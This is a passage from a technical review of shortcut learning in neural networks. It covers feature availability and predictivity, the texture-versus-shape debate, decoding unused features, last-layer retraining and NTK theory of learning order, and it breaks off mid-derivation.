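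Sensitivity to feature $i$ is defined by rescaling the feature by a factor $b_i$, recomputing how much of each eigenfunction the predictor contains, and measuring the alignment between the old and new predictors. The alignment is 1 if the two predictors are the same up to a positive constant factor. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ of order $m$ is the $m$-th derivative of this alignment with respect to $b_i$ at $b_i = 1$. If the two features have equal sensitivities at every order, the network counts as unbiased. Otherwise, the sensitivities at the lowest order where they differ determine which feature the network favors.

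In a linear network the sensitivities are always equal, because with a single eigenfunction the rescaling changes the predictor's size and nothing else. In a ReLU network the rescaling changes the mix of the two eigenfunctions. The sensitivities still agree up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth. With $t_i = a_i\mu_i$, the difference is

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\,(t_1t_2)^8}{(t_1^2 + t_2^2)^9}\,(t_1^2 - t_2^2).$$

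Everything before the last bracket is positive, so whether the network favors the more available feature depends on the sign of

$$\big((a_1\mu_1)^2 - (a_2\mu_2)^2\big)\,(a_1 - a_2).$$

A positive sign means that the network favors the more available feature, and a negative sign means that it favors the less available one. If the features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever the amplifications differ. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the means are 1.04 and 1.28, and the network favors the shortcut once $a_1/a_2$ exceeds 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24. If the shortcut's predictivity is only 0.6, the threshold rises to about 5.

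The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. If the features contribute equally, so that $a_1\mu_1 = a_2\mu_2$, stretching one of them by 10% reduces the alignment by less than one part in ten trillion. The theorem concerns the difference between two effects of this order of magnitude, and it does not show whether a network at a ratio of 1.3 would have a bias large enough to measure.

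Reading $\mu$ as predictivity is also a problem, because it assumes noise of size one, as in the experiments. But the proof lets the noise shrink toward zero, and in that limit both features always predict the class correctly. The theorem then compares the distance between the class clusters along each feature. Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the exact ReLU kernel to 50 examples from each class and found the same pattern. However, the noise in that check was 0.01 and the smallest mean was 0.1, so even the weaker feature practically never predicted the wrong class.

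The linear theorem is also weaker than it sounds. Written in terms of the hidden values, its one eigenfunction gives feature $i$ a weight of $a_i^2\mu_i$. If the means are equal and the shortcut's $a_i$ is 64 times the core feature's, the shortcut gets 4,096 times the weight. By the reliance measure used in the experiments, such a predictor would be about as biased as possible. It counts as unbiased only because sensitivity depends on whether rescaling changes the form of the predictor. The trained linear networks were nearly unbiased for a different reason, which is that the best linear fit to noisy data cancels the amplification. The distinction matters for theories of gradient starvation, in which linear models can also neglect a feature.

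### Features that are hard to decode

Amplification makes a feature stronger without making it harder to compute. Hermann and colleagues also varied how hard the core feature was to compute by passing it through extra tanh layers, while giving both features the same amplification. Over three runs per setting, networks were again biased toward the feature that was easier to recover. This fits earlier work they cite, in which networks usually relied on the feature that was easier to decode from an untrained network.

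*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses the same two concepts but much harder features. Each feature is a string of $d$ bits. A hidden rule selects half of the bits, and the feature indicates one class if an odd number of the selected bits are ones and the other class if the number is even. Random flips determine how predictive the feature is. Longer strings make the feature less available because the network has more possible selections to search through, and finding only some of the selected bits doesn't improve its predictions.

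In one experiment, Paren combined five short features with a predictivity of 0.6 and one longer feature that was always right, and trained on 8,000 examples. A fully connected network and a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) both reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training set, but neither learned to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits (14 or more when the weak features had only two bits each). A few dozen examples are in principle enough to identify the hidden selection, but the networks memorized the training examples instead. A parity rule is short to state, so this result is hard to explain with any account that equates availability with a short description.

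More data can overcome the difference in availability. Paren also paired an 8-bit feature of predictivity 0.85 with another feature of 6 to 12 bits and varying predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, though the transformer also got more training steps as the dataset grew. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in all their vector experiments, so their results don't show how much of the bias would remain with more data.

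Paren notes that availability has no agreed definition and uses string length as a stand-in. On single noisy features, low predictivity reduced the transformer's performance less than the fully connected network's, but long strings reduced it more. Paren cautions that this is not a pure comparison of architectures, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularization.

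Availability and predictivity are not always independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links shortcuts to the leading eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. In that paper, a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. Hermann and colleagues can vary the two separately because they define availability by how they build the input. A measure taken from a model trained on the labels will usually reflect both.

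### Pixel area and backgrounds

To move from vectors to images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in 224-by-224-pixel images. The circle's color encoded the shortcut and the square's color the core feature. The square covered 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle covered up to five times as many. When both colors were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased toward the circle even when its color was less predictive than the square's.

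A background fills far more of a photograph than a bird does, so the same effect could explain the results on Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues sampled 1,200 training images in which the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 became more accurate on test images where bird and background agreed, and much less accurate where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same happened on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling in place of the background. They conclude that the background and the smile must be more available, since predictivity cannot account for the difference.

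This inference by elimination has a gap, because the optimal classifier receives the bird's type with an error of only 1%, whereas the network has to learn what waterbirds look like from 1,200 pictures, starting from random weights. The network almost certainly cannot identify them with 99% accuracy, and a classifier that is unsure about the bird should give the background more weight. Some of the excess reliance on the background may therefore be a sensible response to a poorly learned core feature. If low availability just means being hard to learn, then the comparison with the optimal classifier cannot separate a bias from a lack of data.

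Changing the background directly gives better evidence. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background, turned the background gray, blurred it, or added one of two kinds of noise, and trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. They then tested the networks on birds shown against the wrong background. Accuracy was higher when the bird was larger and when the background was smaller, less colorful, blurrier or noisier. The same pattern appeared when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Maps of which pixels influenced the output showed that the networks relied mainly on the background when birds were small and on the bird when it was large.

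These changes isolate availability less cleanly than amplification, which preserves all the information in the input. A heavily blurred lake may be hard to tell from a forest by any method, so heavy blurring can reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability. Enlarging the bird makes it more available but also makes the background less available. Graying the background is probably the cleanest of these changes, since a person can still recognize a gray lake.

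### The dispute over texture

Texture is the best-known example of an available feature. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested ImageNet networks on cue-conflict images, in which an algorithm combines the shape of one object, such as an airplane, with the surface pattern of another, such as a clock. Convolutional networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Hermann and colleagues cite this as a case where networks favor one feature over another.

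Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding, arguing that the original test had three flaws. The texture samples also contained color and fragments of shape. The algorithm applied the texture to the whole picture, including the background, so the texture covered more area than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

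The second flaw is a difference in amplification, and the experiment with circles and squares suggests which way it should shift the result. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this by removing the background texture and leaving the object unchanged. The networks' shape scores rose, although the shape information had not changed.

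Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to destroy global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to destroy local shape. They suppressed texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of the original.

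| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without most of the texture and only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the same architecture relied much more on texture when they trained it on satellite and aerial images, and more on color when they trained it on medical images, so a network's preference for a cue depends partly on the data.

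The two most important columns are not quite comparable, because the shuffle suppressed shape more strongly than the smoothing filter suppressed texture. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between the pieces. In a stronger test that suppressed two cues at once, networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only color. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions, since small fragments of contour count as local shape in one study and as texture in the other.

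The two methods also measure different things. A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues point to different answers, while suppression shows which cues it needs to classify accurately. A network could follow texture in a conflict and still lose little accuracy when texture is suppressed, because shape is enough to classify ordinary photographs. The conflict test is more relevant for predicting what happens when a spurious feature reverses, provided that its images present both cues fairly.

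Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people agreed poorly about which texture the original cue-conflict images showed. The agreement score was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. When networks could choose among all their ImageNet classes, they named the texture in 21% of cases and the shape in 4%, so the usual score measures a preference between answers that the networks seldom gave. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that each show either a clear shape or a clear texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference.

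Kim and colleagues' score also has a weakness, because a value near 0.5 partly results from how they selected the classes. They chose ten that are easy to recognize by shape and ten that are easy to recognize by texture, and aimed for similar accuracy on both. None of their new images puts shape and texture in conflict. Kim and colleagues fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine-grained texture. It is still unsettled whether texture is more available than shape to ImageNet networks, and results so far have changed with the area, clarity and choice of the test images.

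## Measurements inside trained networks: is the unused feature absent or only unused?

Shuffling a feature shows whether a network's output depends on it, but not whether the network still represents it somewhere inside. The last layer of a classifier is linear. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations that reach it, from what is called the penultimate layer, the logit is

$$f(x) = w\cdot h(x) + b.$$

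Suppose that swapping the birds in a set of photographs leaves the network's output unchanged. Either $h(x)$ contains no information about the bird, or it does and $w$ gives that information almost no weight. In the first case, the network has to learn new features. In the second, the repair needs little data and computation, because one can keep every other layer and fit a new $w$ on a small set of images in which bird and background are uncorrelated.

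To test whether an unused feature is absent from a network or present but unused, researchers freeze the network and train a decoder, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's activations. Success does not prove that training created the feature, because a network with random weights also preserves much of the information in its input. The fair baseline is therefore a decoder trained on activations from the same network before training. If the decoder fails, the feature may still be present in a form that this type of decoder could not learn from the available data.

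### Decoding features from hidden activations

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. Decoders could recover all three features from the upper layers of two untrained convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Color was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When a network was trained to classify one of these features, with the other two uncorrelated with the label, that feature became easier to decode unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance.

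When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mainly represented one of them. They favored color over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily each feature could be decoded before training. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, so training can weaken a feature that would have solved the task. The matching order suggests that measuring decodability before training, which takes little compute, could predict which feature a network will use. The evidence so far covers only three visual features and one artificial pair.

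The artificial pair gives the clearest case of a missing feature. Each input had 32 bits. The easy feature depended on the first 16 bits, and a single linear layer could extract it. The hard feature was the parity of two of the other 16 bits, which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature did so from 50% to 100%. They trained a fully connected network on 256 examples and decoded the features from its final hidden layer.

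As the easy feature became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on the hard feature less. The network already preferred the easy feature when it was right 80% of the time, even though the hard feature was right more often. Decoders could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

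A linear decoder might miss a feature that the activations encode nonlinearly, so Hermann and Lampinen also tried decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better. A decoder could still recover a single input bit from either half about 80% of the time. If that figure applies to both bits of the parity and the errors are independent, combining the two decoded bits gives the right parity 68% of the time, which is better than chance but far from a usable feature.

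Comparing whole activation patterns would have been misleading here. Hermann and Lampinen trained another network to report both features, and its activations closely resembled those of a network trained only on the easy feature.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn a feature well even when its predictions rely on a shortcut. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively, but on the same birds against plain gray it was about 94% in all three cases. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%, so even the network trained only on matching backgrounds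 recognized birds nearly as well.

They also found that the logit for a complete picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network computed the two almost separately, and a large background logit could outweigh the bird's.

If so, changing the weights in the sum should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last layer and fitted a logistic regression to the activations of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. They penalized the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the original and new last layers.

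| Earlier layers | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, refitted | CelebA, original | CelebA, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

The gains in the first row come with a drop of about four points in average accuracy on each dataset. Training the whole network to minimize the loss on the worst group gave similar results, 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

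The network did not learn these features from the balanced images. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. Refitting the last layer could also work about as well when the original network relied much more on the background. With a stronger weight penalty, the original Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy fell to 24.1%, but refitting its last layer still gave 88.0%.

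### Later limits on the refit

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer on held-out images gave no improvement over ordinary training when those images had the same group balance as the training set, although some earlier researchers had reported gains in that case. When the held-out images were better balanced, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Neural collapse, which they had first suspected as the cause of the gains, did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. In neural collapse, the activations for all training images of a class shrink toward a single point, which held-out images would escape.

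The repair therefore needs examples that break the correlation, and finding them usually requires labeling the spurious attribute or a substitute for it. This makes the method less convenient, but the claim that the core feature is present still holds, because balanced examples could not help a linear layer if the activations contained nothing useful to reweight.

An unused feature may also be easier to decode from an earlier layer than from the penultimate one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to each layer of frozen networks, using data in which the training correlation no longer held. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the penultimate one by 16.8 points on colored digits and by 6.3 points in the worst group of MultiCelebA, a variant of CelebA. For vision transformers, the gain on colored digits was only 1.1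 points. Nonlinear classifiers gave similar results, so the later layers had probably lost information rather than merely rearranged it. Hermann and Lampinen had seen a similar decline in AlexNet, where unused features were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in the layers after it. A feature can thus be present halfway through a network and mostly gone by the end, in which case refitting the last layer underestimates what the network learned.

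Refitting the last layer changes some preferences only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures. On the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images gave a share of 81.4%.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that the method assumes ordinary training learns both features, an assumption that still lacks theoretical justification.

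### Dependence on a few directions of the input

Decoders and balanced refits require someone to name the feature in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that avoids this. Let $P$ be a matrix that projects a $d$-dimensional input onto $k$ directions, and let $P_\perp$ project it onto the rest. A network $f$ has the bias if $k$ is much smaller than $d$ and, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

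$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x),$$

while a separate model trained on $P_\perp x$ alone still classifies accurately. The first condition is a shuffling test applied to everything outside the $k$ directions at once. The second excludes the harmless case in which the other directions have no relation to the label.

Their main theorem concerns a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units. The input coordinates are independent of each other once the label is fixed. The first coordinate is at least $\gamma$ for positive examples and at most $-\gamma$ for negative ones, so a threshold separates the classes. No other coordinate allows this, but at least one separates them nonlinearly, as a slab does. Training is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the cross-entropy loss. If $\gamma \ge 1$, and if training converges and meets some technical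 conditions, the result is a maximum-margin classifier. Written out, it is

$$f(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,1+\gamma x_1) - \max(0,\,1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}.$$

The network does not depend on the other coordinates, however many there are. The theorem by Shah and colleagues left open whether longer training on cross-entropy would eventually make the network use the slab. In this idealized setting, it would not. The unused features are also absent from the hidden layer, because every hidden unit depends on $x_1$ alone, so no new output weights could recover them.

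That conclusion applies to the rich regime, in which the hidden weights move far enough to learn new features. A different scale of initial weights leads to the lazy regime, which the neural tangent kernel describes. For a narrower dataset in this regime, Morwani and colleagues prove that the predicted label again depends only on the first coordinate. But the hidden weights barely move from their random starting values, so the hidden units still respond to every coordinate. Two networks can therefore ignore the same feature in their predictions even if only one of them still responds to it in its hidden units.

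Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 activations that a frozen, ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 produced for each image. In the rich regime, they took $P$ from the strongest directions of the trained network's first-layer weights. They then mixed pairs of test inputs. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy on unmixed inputs | Accuracy, other directions swapped | Accuracy, kept directions swapped |
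|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, all classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

On Waterbirds, swapping 2,045 of the 2,048 directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The 62.5% in the last column is near chance, since more than three quarters of the birds are landbirds. The logits were less stable than the predicted labels. Swapping the other directions changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size, so the approximate equality in the definition holds only loosely. A second network trained on the remaining directions also classified well, and Morwani and colleagues combined the two networks into an ensemble.

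These figures are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem, because one direction can combine several features. A linear classifier with two classes depends on exactly one direction of its input, even if that direction combines the bill, feet, plumage and background. The second condition does not fully exclude such cases. The best classifier for two normally distributed classes with the same spread uses a single direction, and the remaining directions can still predict the label on their own without improving on that classifier's predictions. Dependence on three directions in Waterbirds therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the bird, or even that it favored the background. Because the ResNet-50 was frozen, the experiment tests which of its features a small added network uses and cannot show whether training on pixels would have produced them.

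### Why the results differ

In the Waterbirds result, the features that recognize birds evidently came largely from ImageNet pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, refitting the last layer gave only 53.9% accuracy in the worst group, little better than guessing. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% after the same refit. They attribute the poor result from random weights to the small Waterbirds training set.

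For a pretrained network, the background in Waterbirds may not be an easier feature than the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the background was the label and the bird was the spurious feature. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 73.8% in the usual version, so the bird interfered with recognizing the background almost as much as the reverse.

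The CelebA result is better evidence that ordinary training can learn a core feature it underuses, because the refit reached 85.0% without pretraining. But CelebA has more than thirty times as many training images as Waterbirds, and its core feature is hair color. Color was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks in Hermann and Lampinen's images, so the result may not hold for hard features.

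Whether a decoder can recover the unused feature also depends on how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half, the spurious feature, showed a zero or a one. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a decoder recovered the bottom half nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100%, the network's own worst-group accuracy was zero on all three tasks, but a decoder could still recover the digits and the clothes, though not the vehicles.

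A control experiment changes how to interpret the results at 100% correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a decoder to the complete images. The decoder identified the bottom halves with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks trained on both halves at full correlation did about the same on clothes and vehicles, and better only on digits (99%). For clothes, the decoder's success at full correlation is therefore no evidence that the network learned the core feature, since a decoder does about as well with filters learned only from zeros and ones. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore photographs when the digit always predicts the label.

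A network may still not learn the core feature when the shortcut is only partly correlated with the label. In Hermann and Lampinen's parity experiment, the network preferred the easy feature even when that feature was wrong for one example in five. The hard feature was itself wrong for one in ten, so learning it could not remove all of the error. When both features were right 90% of the time, adding the hard one could improve the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy. The training set also had only 256 examples, so with the easy feature at 80%, only about 51 contradicted it, few enough for a network to memorize. In the two-part images, by contrast, the core feature was always right, so every example that contradicted the shortcut supported the core feature.

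Longer training can make a feature easier or harder to decode. In one case Hermann and Lampinen followed, the easy feature was right 65% of the time. The network learned that feature first and the hard one later, and the easy one then became harder to decode. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also reports that the part of the logits due to spurious features converges much faster than the part due to core features. In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, hidden units learned a parity feature only after about 500 steps, and only when the shortcut was wrong often enough. A nearly perfect shortcut suppressed the parity feature. A feature that is learned slowly could therefore look absent if it is decoded too early.

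Morwani and colleagues observed a change in the opposite direction. They tracked the effective rank of the first-layer weights, which measures how many directions of the input those weights substantially use. In the rich regime it dropped sharply toward the end of training, so more training left the hidden layer with less information about the unused directions. The effect of further training may depend on the remaining error, which would reconcile the findings. While the shortcut still misclassifies many examples, further training can teach the network the core feature. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training mostly increases the margins, which it can do by strengthening the directions already in use.

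## Theory of which feature gradient descent learns first

A network learns features at different speeds, and learning the first one reduces the error that would drive it to learn the others. The cause of these differences depends largely on the size of the initial weights. For a very wide network with ordinary initial weights, the neural tangent kernel gives exact formulas for the speeds. A network that starts with very small weights has to build its features during training and tends to do so one after another.

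### Learning speeds with a fixed kernel

Let $e(x) = y(x) - f(x)$ be the error at input $x$. With squared error, a small gradient step changes the output at $x$ by the learning rate $\eta$ times the average of $k(x,x')\,e(x')$ over the training examples $x'$. If the error happens to be a multiple of one of the kernel's eigenfunctions, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda_i$ of it. A general error is a sum of such components, and the size $c_i$ of each one shrinks independently:

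$$c_i(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,c_i(0).$$

A component with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn. The formula requires squared error, small steps, and a network so wide that its kernel doesn't change during training. It applies to any data, which affect it only through the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues.

For the bird photographs, let $y=\pm1$ stand for the bird and $a=\pm1$ for the background, and suppose that the kernel is

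$$k(x,x') = \beta_c\, y y' + \beta_s\, a a',$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images in which the two agree. If both strengths equal $\beta$, the eigenfunctions are $y+a$, which is zero on every minority image, and $y-a$, which is zero on every majority image. Their eigenvalues are $2\alpha\beta$ and $2(1-\alpha)\beta$. At 95% agreement, these are $1.9\beta$ and $0.1\beta$, so the network fits the majority groups 19 times as fast as the minority groups. When its output on the majority images has reached 95% of the target, its output on the minority images has reached only 15%. The two features are equally strong in this example, so the delay comes entirely from their correlation.

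### When the spurious feature leads

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses the same kernel to work out which feature leads at the start of training with cross-entropy. Averaged over random initial weights, the first logits are zero and the remaining error is 0.5 on every example. The parts of image $j$'s logit that come from the bird and from the background then grow at the rates

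$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\beta_c\,y_jy_i\cdot\frac{y_i}{2} = \frac{\beta_c}{2}\,y_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\beta_s\,a_ja_i\cdot\frac{y_i}{2} = \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}\,a_j.$$

The second rate contains the factor $2\alpha-1$ because $a_iy_i$ is +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The spurious feature therefore leads when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

At 95% agreement, $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% agreement, it has to be twice as strong, and at 55%, ten times as strong.

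When the condition holds, the average margin on minority images becomes negative as soon as training starts, and their loss rises above its initial value of $\log 2$. In a second version of the model, the two strengths vary from image to image, so the outcome can differ within a minority group. The network's prediction for a landbird in front of a faint, distant pond might improve from the beginning, while its prediction for a landbird in front of open sea gets worse.

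The rule covers only an initial period of unspecified length. It assumes a very wide network made of two parts that share no weights, one receiving only the bird and the other only the background. In the simple version, the network also cannot tell one waterbird from another, so it cannot memorize individual images. The spurious feature's lead is temporary in this kernel, at least with squared error. As long as the background sometimes mismatches the label, training converges to $f=y$, which uses the bird alone. Lasting reliance on the background must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as noisy features, memorization or an early end to training. The paper also treats the two features' strengths as unknown, so they must be measured before the rule can predict which feature will lead on real photographs.

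### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* asks where large eigenvalues come from. It studies a linear network, whose kernel is the inner product $\langle x,x'\rangle$, on data that form normally distributed clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the means are perpendicular to each other, the eigenfunction along $\mu_k$ has the eigenvalue

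$$\lambda_k = \sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

If the cluster means have equal length, the network fits the direction of a larger cluster sooner. When two clusters have nearly the same mean, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on water may be such a pair, since most of their pixels show the same kind of scene.

Large clusters can also keep more influence after training. In the best linear fit under squared error, the weight along $\mu_k$ has size

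$$\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

If two clusters have means of length one and contain 95% and 5% of the examples, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33 when the variance is 0.1. When the variance is 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears. The lasting advantage therefore depends on variation within each cluster, which the kernel theorem of Hermann and colleagues assumes is negligible. The result about final weights does not require a wide network, because it describes the best linear function regardless of how a network reaches it.

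To extend the idea to nonlinear networks, the paper measures the availability of any labeling $g$ of the training images, written as a vector of +1s and −1s:

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

Here $K$ is the trained network's kernel on a sample of 500 images, and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is its overall size. The value is high when $g$ lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. On colored digits, after 1,000 updates with cross-entropy, the color labeling's availability exceeded that of the true labels by $0.098\pm0.013$. In another digit task, where the shortcut was a patch in the corner, availability rose with patch size. Pretraining could reverse the order. In a cat-versus-dog task with fur color as the shortcut, color was more available to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, but the true labels were more available to one pretrained on ImageNet. The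 networks' predictions changed in the same way.

The evidence from Waterbirds and CelebA is weaker. The shortcut labeling for Waterbirds counts only waterbirds on water as waterbirds, which is how the trained network tended to classify the test images. This labeling differs from the true one on 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about six in a sample of 500. The reported difference in availability with cross-entropy is $0.015\pm0.045$, which is indistinguishable from zero. Relabeling those 56 birds as landbirds also brings the labeling closer to one that calls every bird a landbird, which is easy to learn because it is constant.

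The paper shows that a second shortcut of this kind can distort the measure. In a version of Waterbirds with birds 40% smaller, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights ended up following the background more closely than the bird, even though the background labeling had lower measured availability than the true labeling. The network had first learned to call every image a landbird, and the true labels are closer to that constant answer than the background labels are. The measure can therefore miss a shortcut that the network learns after a stronger one, even if the later shortcut has more influence on the trained network.

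### Low-order statistics first

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, and the other theories below do not rely on a fixed kernel, but one proposal about the order of learning starts from the statistics of the data instead of from the network. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, expand the average loss around the mean input $\mu$. For a single input coordinate, the expansion is

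$$\mathbb E[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb E[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb E[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

With many coordinates, the second-order terms contain the covariances of pairs, and the third-order terms contain the joint statistics of triples. The factorials in the denominators make the later terms small at first, so the network should learn to use means before covariances, and covariances before more complicated statistics. This heuristic argument assumes a smooth loss whose higher derivatives start out reasonably small, and it doesn't prove that the terms grow in order.

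Belrose and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained on ordinary images. In one test, they edited images of one class so that each pixel's distribution matched that of another class. A Pekingese edited toward the goldfish class still looks like a dog, but its fur is redder and the grass is darker. Networks tended to assign such images to the target class between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, most often at about 500. In another test, they generated images that matched a class's means and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks got better at classifying these images at first, then got worse as they started to depend on higher-order statistics.

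As with the image networks, the loss of Pythia language models first fell and then rose on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs, but it fell again late in training. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to the models learning the statistics of each text from the text itself.

These results also support the assumption by Shah and colleagues that a digit is simpler than a photograph. Low-order statistics (means and covariances) are enough to generate clearly recognizable digits, but CIFAR-10 images generated from them look nothing like their classes.

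### Small initial weights and plateaus

In the kernel approximation, all components of the error start shrinking at once. A network with very small initial weights can instead leave one component almost untouched until it has learned another. The simplest example multiplies each feature by two weights, $f=\sum_i u_iv_iz_i$. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$, and the gradient for $v_i$ to $u_i$, so both weights barely move while both are tiny. If the features are uncorrelated with variance one, the loss is squared error, and the two weights in each pair start equal, their product $w_i=u_iv_i$ follows

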